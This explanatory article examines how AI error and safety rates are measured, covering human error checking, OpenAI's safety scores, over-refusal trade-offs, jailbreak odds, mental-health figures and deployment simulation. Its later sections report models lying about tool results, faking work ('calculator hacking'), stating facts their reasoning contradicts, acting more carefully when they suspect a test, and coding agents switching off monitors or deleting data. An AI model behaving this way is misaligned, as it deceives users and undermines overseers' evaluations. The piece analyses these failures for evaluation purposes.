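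One reason is that people who keep finding nothing give up sooner on each image. They also become less willing to report seeing something. In vigilance studies, attention also declines during a long watch for rare signals, often within half an hour.

Skipping citation checks can be rational when errors are rare. Suppose a lawyer takes five minutes to check a citation. If one citation in 20 is wrong, the lawyer finds an error about every 100 minutes. If one in 200 is wrong, finding an error takes nearly 17 hours on average, and the lawyer may reasonably decide to do something else, even though that one error could lose the case.

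A warning sign is also less likely to indicate an error when errors are rare. Suppose an odd phrase is ten times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. If 10% of answers are wrong, an answer with the phrase has a 53% chance of being wrong, and most readers would check it. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 9%, and a busy reader may not check.

The low-prevalence effect is a reasonable prediction for people checking a language model's text, but not yet an established result. Dratsch and colleagues used a single error rate, 30%, so their experiment can't show what happens when errors become rarer. Reading a legal argument also differs from searching an image, because a reader can know that a statement is false without looking for errors.

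A simple example shows what's at stake. A model answers 10,000 questions, and a new version halves its error rate from 4% to 2%.

| Per 10,000 answers | Old version | New version, users equally alert | New version, users less alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Share that users catch | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Errors that users miss | 120 | 60 | 120 |

In the last column, the developer can truthfully announce 50% fewer errors, but users act on as many wrong answers as before. This requires the share of errors that users miss to double, here from 30% to 60%, which is possible only if they were catching at least half of the errors to begin with. The least careful users therefore still benefit from a more accurate model. If they were already missing 80% of errors, halving the error rate would cut the number they miss by at least 37.5%, even if they stopped checking altogether.

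Users can also catch a smaller share of errors while staying just as alert, if developers fix the obvious errors first. Suppose lawyers catch 90% of invented cases but only 25% of wrong claims about real ones. If a new version of a research tool invents far fewer cases but makes wrong claims about real ones as often as before, lawyers will catch a smaller share of its errors overall.

| Per 10,000 citations | Old version | New version |
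|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 60 | 10 |
| Real cases, wrongly described | 40 | 40 |
| All errors | 100 | 50 |
| Errors that lawyers catch | 64 | 19 |
| Errors that lawyers miss | 36 | 31 |

The error rate halves again, but missed errors fall by only 14%. Someone counting only the errors that lawyers caught would see a 70% fall and conclude that the problem was nearly solved. Charlotin's count could be falling partly for this reason, although the numbers in the table are invented and nobody knows the real ones.

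### Checks that help

The most reliable checks don't depend on a reader becoming suspicious. Software can look up every citation in a filing and flag those that match no known case. Charlotin has built such a checker, PelAIkan, and so has an interest in people using one. Such a check would have stopped the invented cases in *Mata*, whereas asking ChatGPT for the opinions produced more invented text.

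Courts have started to require filers to check their citations. In 2026 one US state changed its rules so that filers must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes the new wording). Making filers responsible for checking doesn't ensure that they check well. In April, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again and then cited one in the next sentence, as a justice noted (Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*).

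Checking that a cited case exists isn't enough to catch false legal claims. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which a lawyer learned that quotations in a brief weren't in the cited decisions, though the decisions were real. The lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the false account of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. Brinsa notes that this lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Software could have found the false quotations by searching the decisions for the exact words, but someone still had to read the cases to correct the argument.

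Thomson Reuters is right that links to sources help, because readers can check the sources more quickly. Links help most when they lead to the exact passage meant to support the claim. If a link opens the first page of a 40-page opinion, the reader still has to find the relevant passage, and the link may reassure readers who don't look for it.

Stated uncertainty works differently, by helping people decide where to spend their time. When Smyth adjusted the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence for using wording such as "I am not sure" instead of a uniformly confident tone. But such wording helps only to the extent that the model's confidence predicts whether its answers are right. A confidently wrong answer would still look safe, and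 perhaps safer than before, because other answers had been marked as uncertain.

The hospital could measure how well its own staff detect errors by planting some in drafts and removing any that staff miss before a patient sees them. Planting 50 errors among 500 drafts would show how well staff do when one draft in ten is wrong. To find out whether they do worse when errors are rare, the hospital would have to repeat the exercise at a realistic rate. At one error in 100 drafts, 50 planted errors would require 5,000 drafts, which is a lot for a trial, but a busy department could review that many in a few months. The results would give the hospital a figure for undetected errors, which a developer's hallucination rate does not measure.

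## ChatGPT's safety percentages on difficult prompts

Most conversations give a model no occasion to produce a harmful response, so OpenAI tests each new ChatGPT model on difficult conversations that earlier models handled badly. This makes a rare failure common enough to count, much as a hospital does when it plants errors in draft notes.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rules in 41.5% of the test conversations about gore. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its models tended to get wrong. Scores on such tests look poor next to the 99.53% harmless responses that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai.

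### How OpenAI makes the scores

Each test is a set of conversations about one kind of content that OpenAI restricts, such as hate or self-harm. The new model responds to each conversation, and another language model grades the response against the relevant policy. The score, which OpenAI calls not_unsafe, is the share of responses that the grader doesn't flag as breaking the policy. A score of 0.93 means a harmful-response rate of 7% on that set.

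In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI calls its main measure the "safe completion rate" and applies it to the model's actions as well as its words. The name comes from a training change that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to help fully or to refuse, while GPT-5 learned to give as much help as the policy allows, such as by answering a biology question in general terms without laboratory detail. A refusal and a helpful but safe answer both pass, so the score doesn't measure how useful the model is.

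OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that recent models did almost perfectly on the older, "standard" set of requests, so it no longer separated better models from worse ones. OpenAI replaced it with Production Benchmarks, which uses realistic conversations with several exchanges. The company expected lower scores on the new test and planned to stop publishing results from the old set.

The replacement stayed difficult for about a year. By September 2026, gore was the only category that GPT-6 Astra hadn't saturated, according to *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an outside review. OpenAI has since added harder tests on self-harm and violence, in which the model has to infer the user's intent from the whole conversation because no single message reveals it.

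OpenAI warns in multiple system cards that error rates on these tests "are not representative of average production traffic". It estimates error rates in ordinary use separately, by rerunning past conversations with the new model.

### Eight categories and their average

The first eight rows of the table show scores from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card. The last row is their simple average, which OpenAI doesn't report.

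| Share of outputs not judged unsafe | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 94.0% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 96.2% | 98.1% |
| Hate | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 91.7% | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 70.8% | 58.5% |
| Sexual content | 94.4% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 93.8% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
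| Average | 93.1% | 93.0% | 92.1% |

Luna has the lowest average safety percentage of the three models, but it matched or beat GPT-5.5 Thinking in every category except gore. Without gore, Luna would average 96.9% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 95.0%.

How much weight to give the gore score is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's gore policy covers graphic or gratuitously gory content, but not help with real violence, which belongs to another category. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, doesn't object to gore if the user wants it, but he treats a low score as a warning that the developer may not have full control of the model (Mowshowitz, *GPT-5.6: The System Card*, 2026). In an average that weights the categories equally, a point lost on gore counts as much as a point lost on sexual content involving minors, and few people would agree with that weighting.

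Violations within a category also differ in severity, which the score doesn't reflect. In OpenAI's tests, the faster of its two main GPT-5 models scored significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers then read the outputs and found that they broke the policy but were of low severity.

In August 2026, OpenAI also published separate test results for users under 18, for whom the rules are stricter on subjects such as dieting and dangerous challenges. In difficult conversations about eating disorders, the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol met the teen standard 80.8% of the time, up from 63.5% for the model it replaced. It still failed in about one in five of these conversations, which a parent couldn't learn from the scores for adults.

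### When "comparable" hides a change

In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI described the model as comparable to GPT-5.3 Instant in all categories except gore, where its score fell from 86.7% to 70.3%, and sexual content, where it fell from 85.7% to 80.6%. By "comparable", OpenAI meant that the other differences weren't statistically significant. The score for hate fell more than the score for sexual content, from 90.4% to 82.7%, but the drop wasn't significant, most likely because the hate set has fewer conversations.

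The extremism set probably has only 53 conversations, since every extremism score in OpenAI's May, July and August cards equals a whole number of passes out of 53. GPT-5.3 Instant passed all 53 conversations and GPT-5.5 Instant failed three, for a score of 94.3%.

OpenAI compared the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the conversations that one model passed and the other failed. If the models were equally safe, three such conversations would all favor the same model a quarter of the time. For the result to be significant at the usual 5% level, the new model would have had to fail six conversations, which would have cut its score from 100% to 88.7%. The test couldn't detect a moderate change in this category, so "comparable" doesn't rule one out.

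### One model with two scores

OpenAI also warns against comparing scores from different cards, because its policies, graders and conversations change. The effect can be large, as with GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI scored at its launch in May 2026 and again in August, when it listed later updates in separate columns.

| GPT-5.5 Instant | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 82.7% | 100% |
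| Gore | 70.3% | 60.4% |
| Self-harm | 87.8% | 84.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 81.0% | 82.9% |

GPT-5.5 Instant's harmful-response rate for hate went from 17.3% in May to zero in the August card, although the model was apparently the same. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.2%, a harmful-response rate of 1.8%. This is slightly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant's result in the same card, but would appear to be an improvement of more than 15 points if compared with GPT-5.5 Instant's May figure.

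### Refusals and outside filters

OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* pairs the safety score with not_overrefuse, which measures over-refusal by the share of benign requests that the model complied with. The biology results in the GPT-6 Astra card include both. "Dual-use" requests could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

| Biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
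| Severe: safe response | 94.3% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Dual-use: safe response | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.2% |
| Benign: no needless refusal | 98.9% | 97.8% | 95.8% |

Astra's unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while its refusals of benign requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. Luna refused 4.2% of the benign requests. OpenAI acknowledges that some of Luna's high scores against jailbreaks may reflect a broader tendency to refuse. Across all topics combined, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 models were less likely than their predecessors to refuse harmless requests, but that overall result would mislead a biologist about how the models handle harmless biology requests.

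SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. At these rates, if people sent a million biology requests and 1,000 of them were harmful, Astra would stop 167 more harmful requests than Sol and turn away about 37,000 more benign ones. That could be worthwhile if one of the 167 would have helped someone make a biological weapon, but not if they were all asking for textbook material. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the responses a model doesn't refuse can vary greatly in risk.

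OpenAI runs its category tests on the model alone, but in ChatGPT, other software can block a response before it reaches the user. When GPT-5.5 Instant scored worse on sexual content, OpenAI pointed to a separate filter meant to stop graphic erotic material. OpenAI also restricts sexual content and gore for users it believes may be under 18, though an adult who asks for gore may get the model's answer unfiltered. The scores probably make ChatGPT look less safe than it is, but they don't measure how much the filters catch.

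Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 instead gives overall rates, each measured with and without the claude.ai system prompt, so readers can compare the prompt's effects on harmful responses and needless refusals. Adding the prompt prevented about 49 harmful responses per 1,000 harmful requests and caused three or four needless refusals per 1,000 benign requests.

Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate without the prompt, 94.67%, isn't comparable to GPT-5.6 Sol's average of 93.0%, because Anthropic sent mostly blunt requests, while OpenAI used conversations in which its earlier models had failed. Mowshowitz suggests that the companies run their tests on each other's models, which would allow a comparison.

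### One attempt and a hundred attempts

A person who wants a harmful answer can keep trying after a refusal. In a test with a fixed set of jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra blocked 98.2% of the attacks that sought the most severe biological help. If every attempt had the same chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that Astra blocked all of n attempts would be

0.982ⁿ

The chance that the model blocks every attack comes to 83% for ten attempts and 16% for a hundred. An attacker who keeps trying can therefore still succeed against a model that blocks nearly every attack.

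Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker who rewords the same failed trick a hundred times is less likely to succeed than the formula suggests. But the 1.8% of attacks that worked might include a few that work every time. Anyone who learned one of those attacks would need only one attempt, and could share the attack with others.

OpenAI therefore also runs a test in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers, and reports a worst-case rate. The model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's n attempts. Astra did better here than earlier models, though the outside review of its card describes the result as "far from 100%".

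The worst-case rate is also more sensitive to mistakes by the grader. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of safe responses at random, a model that never gave unsafe help would average 99% on single attempts but get through a hundred attempts without a flag only 37% of the time. OpenAI cautions that the results vary more with many attempts because the grader, like the model, has to be right every time.

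The per-attempt rate is more useful for estimating how often casual requests succeed, provided that the test requests resemble real ones. The worst-case rate better reflects how a determined attacker would fare against the model alone, without ChatGPT's monitoring software or the risk of losing the account.

### The mental-health update of October 2025

OpenAI's best-known safety percentages concern ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. On October 3, 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour.

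Like the 52.5% reduction in hallucinated claims, this range has no baseline. However, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on difficult conversations before and after the update. The last column below is calculated from those scores.

| Share of outputs not judged unsafe | August 15 version | October 3 version | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% | 90% |
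| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% | 95% |
| Self-harm: intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |

The two largest improvements came on new tests, which OpenAI wrote for this update around cases that its existing models weren't yet handling well. The old version was therefore bound to score badly on them. The self-harm tests, which already existed, didn't put the old version at this disadvantage, and failures on them fell by less than half.

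OpenAI's announcement also included another test, of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new model behaved as desired in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. Failures therefore fell by 61%, from 23% to 9%. Depending on the test, self-harm failures fell by 44%, 47% or 61%, all less than the 65–80% reduction given in the announcement.

The results for emotional reliance vary even more. Failures fell by 95% on the difficult test. According to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns*, a news report, OpenAI also reported about 80% fewer non-compliant responses and a 42% improvement as judged by experts. These figures needn't contradict each other, since the conversations and graders differed, but the update can look like a near-complete fix or a moderate improvement depending on which figure is quoted.

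OpenAI reported that its clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Their disagreements probably reflect different views of good care, for example on how soon to suggest a crisis line. If the disagreements were random mistakes instead, 74% agreement would mean that each clinician was wrong about 15% of the time, and a model that always responded well would score only about 85% with any one of them. A consistent automated grader can still detect an improvement, but the 91% score depends on whose view of good care the grader applies.

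### From 0.15% to 1.2 million people

At the same time, OpenAI estimated how many people have such conversations. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, reported that 0.15% of more than 800 million weekly users had conversations indicating potential suicidal planning or intent. In people, that is

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 a week

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 people according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. It estimated that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The three groups may overlap, so adding them up could count some people twice. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would overstate the yearly number of people, because many are probably counted in more than one week.

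Such small percentages are hard to measure. If the method for spotting these conversations wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million. The method could also miss people who never state their intentions.

The 9% failure rate is a share of responses to difficult prompts, while the 1.2 million people are a share of ChatGPT's users, so multiplying the two doesn't show that ChatGPT responds badly to 108,000 suicidal people a week.

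| Quantity | OpenAI's figure | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| People with signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | All weekly users |
| Failures after the update | 9% | Difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm |
| People harmed by a response | None | People who received a poor response |

The 9% applies to conversations that OpenAI selected for their difficulty. If most of the 1.2 million people have easier conversations, the model would fail far less than 9% of the time. But one person may receive dozens of responses in a week, and any of them could be poor. The number of people who get a poor response could therefore be above or below 108,000.

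The figure of 1.2 million people also doesn't measure harm done by ChatGPT, since many of them were presumably in distress before they opened it. To estimate the harm, researchers would have to find out what people did after a poor response and what they would have done without the chatbot. They would also have to count the people it helped. The Australian Psychological Society's article mentions a family who allege that ChatGPT guided their teenage son to take his own life. A test score can't show whether that is true, because it depends on what the model wrote to one person, probably over many messages.

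A response can also comply with the policy and still fail the user. Mowshowitz argues that the best rate of policy violations in mental-health conversations isn't zero, because someone in danger may need franker help than a cautious company would like. On this view, a score of 99% could mean that the model protects OpenAI better than it helps the user. This is a fair criticism of what the test measures, but it applies less to the worst failures, such as affirming a delusion or giving instructions for self-harm, which almost everyone would consider bad.

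### What a random sample would miss

Difficult tests and ordinary use can give conflicting results. For the August 2026 update, OpenAI had a simulated user hold long conversations about self-harm with GPT-5.6 Sol and the version of GPT-5.5 Instant it replaced, and graded every message the models wrote. The new model scored 90.1% and the old one 96.7%, so the failure rate tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. But when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm.

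The trial with real users may have contained too few difficult conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is as difficult as those in a test set, and a new model fails in 10% of these instead of 3%, the increase is only seven failures per million conversations.

| | Difficult conversations | Failures, old model | Failures, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 100,000 conversations | 10 | 0.3 | 1 |
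| Test set of 1,000 difficult conversations | 1,000 | 30 | 100 |
| 800 million conversations | 80,000 | 2,400 | 8,000 |

In the random sample, the old model would most likely have no failures and the new one perhaps one, which is no evidence of a change. The test set, though a hundredth of the size, would leave little doubt that the new model fails more often. If each of 800 million users had one conversation a week, the new model would fail 5,600 more times a week (last row), all in difficult conversations. The best argument for testing on difficult prompts is that it can detect such a change, even though the resulting percentages don't describe ordinary use.

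Such a test detects only the kinds of failure its makers thought to include. OpenAI builds its test sets from cases its models have already handled badly, so a new kind of harmful response can go unnoticed until someone reports it or a reviewer finds it in real conversations.

OpenAI's simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so another possible explanation for the August result is that the new model does worse only when someone pushes it in ways that people in distress rarely do. OpenAI released the model and promised to keep monitoring it and to investigate why the two results differed.

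## Forecasting harmful outputs per 100,000 messages

Before releasing a model, OpenAI now estimates how often users will get a harmful reply by running the new model on old conversations. It calls this deployment simulation and reports the results as violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI's difficult prompts don't measure this rate, and real traffic can be used to measure it only after release.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

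Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model. In each one, pick a message from the user and delete everything after it, including the current model's reply.
2. Have the new model write its own reply to that message.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
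4. Have another model grade each reply against a fixed list of problems. If it flags 12 replies out of 100,000 for hate, the forecast is 12 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Because the sample is random, most of the conversations are harmless, like most of ChatGPT's ordinary traffic. The main simplification is that the new model writes only one reply. The earlier replies come from the old model, so the simulation could miss a problem that builds up over many of the new model's messages. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several replies in early experiments, but the forecasts didn't improve much.

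The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking checked the replies for 20 kinds of problem. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were misbehaviour, such as pretending to have finished a task.

### How accurate the forecasts were

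The table compares the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with its measured rates after release, for six of the 20 problems.

| Per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
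| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Lying about tools" means misreporting or inventing the result of a tool such as web search. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser to do calculations while presenting this as a search. "Fabricated facts" covers only statements that the model presents as true but its own reasoning contradicts. The rate of 322 per 100,000 is therefore not ChatGPT's hallucination rate, which would also include false statements that are consistent with the model's reasoning.

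OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecasting error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000 messages, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors were much larger. Calculator hacking turned out to be 21 times as common as forecast.

The method did better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. For disallowed content whose real rate changed at least 1.5-fold between one model and the next, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and OpenAI's difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. With the smaller changes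 included, the scores were 20 and 16 out of 27. The simulation still did better in both of these comparisons, but by a smaller margin.

A developer could instead assume that the new model will have the same rates as the old one, which takes much less work. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, and Williams and colleagues found no statistical evidence that it was better overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, so a developer can't rely on the simulation only for those. The simulation does have the advantage that it can predict a new problem, which a forecast of no change never can.

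To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The replayed rates should have matched the real ones, so any gap had to come from the replay itself, such as tools that worked differently. These differences in the replay accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering could therefore improve the forecasts a lot, but the researchers also found that rates often vary more from week to week under one model than they change from one model to the next.

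Williams and colleagues registered the forecasts in the table on April 20, 2026, after GPT-5.4 came out but before they looked at the results. They had registered a first set on March 6, before the launch, and then improved their software. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes in the figures used for comparison. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, which is some reason to trust the rest.

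The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has only one success so far. It would have found calculator hacking before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so the result doesn't show that the search would find rare misbehaviour.

### The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI used the method in its GPT-5.6 system card, though only for Sol. It forecast that its grader would flag about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies for harassment. The measured rate for GPT-5.4 was 63.4, but the 86% difference may come more from the measurement than from the model. OpenAI had changed its replay software so much since the GPT-5.5 card that it couldn't fairly check that card's forecasts against GPT-5.5's real traffic. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also left out the fifth step, which readers need to hold a developer to its forecast.

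OpenAI avoided part of this problem by replaying the same kind of traffic with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and comparing the results, so that flaws in the replay would affect both models. On average, the two had about the same rate of disallowed content. Only two categories changed significantly. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, as mentioned earlier, and poor responses to mental health problems fell from 0.03% to 0.02%.

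OpenAI used Fisher's exact test to decide which changes were significant. The test calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if both models had the same true rate. If OpenAI had replayed 100,000 conversations with each model, the rates for sexual content would mean 50 flagged replies for GPT-5.5 and 70 for Sol. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, so the result would be significant at OpenAI's 10% threshold but not at the more usual 5%.

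A 10% threshold is reasonable for an early warning, since missing a problem does more harm than checking a false alarm. But OpenAI didn't adjust for testing many categories at once. If it tested 11 kinds of content, as in the earlier research, it should expect about one to pass the threshold even if the two models behaved identically. One of the two reported changes could therefore easily be due to chance.

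The simulation and the difficult prompts also showed different changes from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol. On difficult prompts, Sol did much worse on gore and slightly better on sexual content. In the simulation, Sol produced more sexual content, and the only other significant change was in mental health. Both results can be right, because hardly anyone sends extreme requests for gore.

The forecast covers only some of that traffic. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it left out conversations with media such as images. In the research, Williams and colleagues also left out file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Temporary Chats, which people may well choose for private subjects. A hospital with an Enterprise account therefore can't assume that the rates apply to its staff. Before switching models, it could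 run its own small simulation by giving the new version a few thousand past requests and having clinicians read the replies.

Like the scores on difficult prompts, these rates are for the model before any outside filter, and the card doesn't forecast what reaches users. If a filter stopped half of the harassing replies, users would see 4.3 per 100,000 instead of 8.6.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

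When violations are rare, even an accurate grader can produce a misleading rate. Suppose 100,000 replies contain 10 real violations, and the grader catches 90% of violations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable replies (its false-alarm rate). It would flag about 109 replies, of which only 9 are real violations.

| | Replies | Share flagged | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 10 | 90% | 9 |
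| Acceptable replies | 99,990 | 0.1% | about 100 |
| All replies | 100,000 | about 0.11% | about 109 |

Only 9 of the 109 flagged replies, or about 8%, are real violations. The grader classifies 99.9% of all replies correctly, yet the measured violation rate is eleven times the true rate.

OpenAI's harassment grader must have far fewer false alarms than this, at most about 0.009%, because it flagged only 8.6 replies per 100,000 in total. But even at 0.005%, or one acceptable reply in 20,000, about five of those 8.6 flags would be false. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour, and that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others.

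Checking a forecast against real traffic doesn't reveal this problem, because OpenAI uses the same grader for both. If the grader raises 100 false alarms per 100,000 replies both before and after release, the forecast and the later measurement will match at 109, and both will be far too high. The median error of 1.5 therefore measures how well the simulation predicts the grader's output, and the true rate of violations could be quite different.

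People can find false alarms by reading the 109 flagged replies, which wouldn't take long. Missed violations are harder to find, since the one in this example is among almost 99,900 unflagged replies. People could estimate how many violations the grader misses by planting known ones, as a hospital can do with errors in draft notes.

Comparing two models can still be informative when most flags are false. For example, one model might produce 10 real violations per 100,000 replies and another 20, while the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both.

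| Per 100,000 replies | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 10 | 20 |
| Real violations flagged | 9 | 18 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 100 |
| All flags | about 109 | about 118 |

The false alarms cancel out when we subtract one total from the other, so the difference of nine flags is close to the true difference of ten violations. The ratio is badly wrong, however, because real violations have doubled and flags have risen by only 8%. Reporting only that percentage would make a serious change look trivial.

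The false alarms also add noise, so the tester needs a much larger sample. If the grader were perfect, 100,000 replies from each model would be just enough for a doubling from 10 to 20 to pass OpenAI's 10% threshold, but with the grader in the example, the tester would need about 800,000 from each.

The comparison also fails if the grader's false-alarm rate differs between the two models. Suppose the new model discusses sex education more frankly, within the rules, and the false-alarm rate for sexual content rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. The grader would then flag about 20 more replies per 100,000 even if violations hadn't increased. This increase would be as large as the one OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, so someone should read a sample of the extra flagged replies before concluding that the model has got worse.

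### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurred less than once in 200,000 messages in its experiments. Williams and colleagues had about 200,000 conversations for most of the models in the study, so a problem at that rate would appear about once on average, and often not at all. By the rule of three, a sample of 200,000 with no violations shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 67,000.

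A failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would happen 5,000 times in every billion. If each of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in October 2025 sent ten messages a week, they would send 8 billion messages in total, and a failure just too rare for the simulation to measure could happen almost 40,000 times a week. The simulation's limit applies to each kind of failure separately, so several could go unmeasured at once.

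For a service of that size, forty thousand harmful replies a week would be a minor problem if they were only rude, but a disaster if they encouraged people to attempt suicide.

Even a sample of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it. For example, OpenAI could sample conversations about weapons at 50 times their normal rate and count each failure in them as one fiftieth of a failure. It would see many more of these failures and could still estimate how common they are in ordinary traffic.

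This correction doesn't account for failures that no old conversation would provoke. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, such as book a flight, people will ask for things that don't appear in old conversations. OpenAI therefore still uses difficult prompts and people hired to attack the model to look for rare, serious failures.

### How often models recognise a test

A model may behave better when clues in the prompt suggest that it is being tested, and its score would then make it look safer than it is. Replayed conversations should contain few such clues because real users wrote the prompts.

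Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own replies and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the share was 98.9% or higher. These tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or doing homework.

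The researchers also counted how often the model's reasoning included an unprompted suggestion that the conversation might be a test of its alignment. This happened in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2–26.8% of responses in conventional alignment tests. The rate in the simulations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

The results for newer models doing longer tasks are less reassuring. When OpenAI simulated the work of coding agents, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced the original traffic, so Astra may raise the possibility of a test more often than they do, even in real work. But if Astra was more careful in those tasks because it suspected a test, its results overstate its safety. OpenAI checked this by leaving out every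 task in which either model had shown such signs. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on suspicion stated in its reasoning.

### A severity scale for coding agents

A coding agent is a model that runs commands and edits files for a programmer, so a bad action can do damage before anyone reads about it. Replays are also harder, because OpenAI can't let an unreleased model delete files or send requests on live systems. Instead, a second model simulates the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool results. This made the replays realistic enough that a judge comparing a simulated session with the real one picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For Astra, the figure was 42.6%.

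OpenAI grades the severity of the agents' behaviour from 0 to 4. Low-severity cases include overstating confidence or exaggerating success. Severity 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, switching off a monitoring system or uploading passwords to an unapproved service. Severity 4 applies only when the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan.

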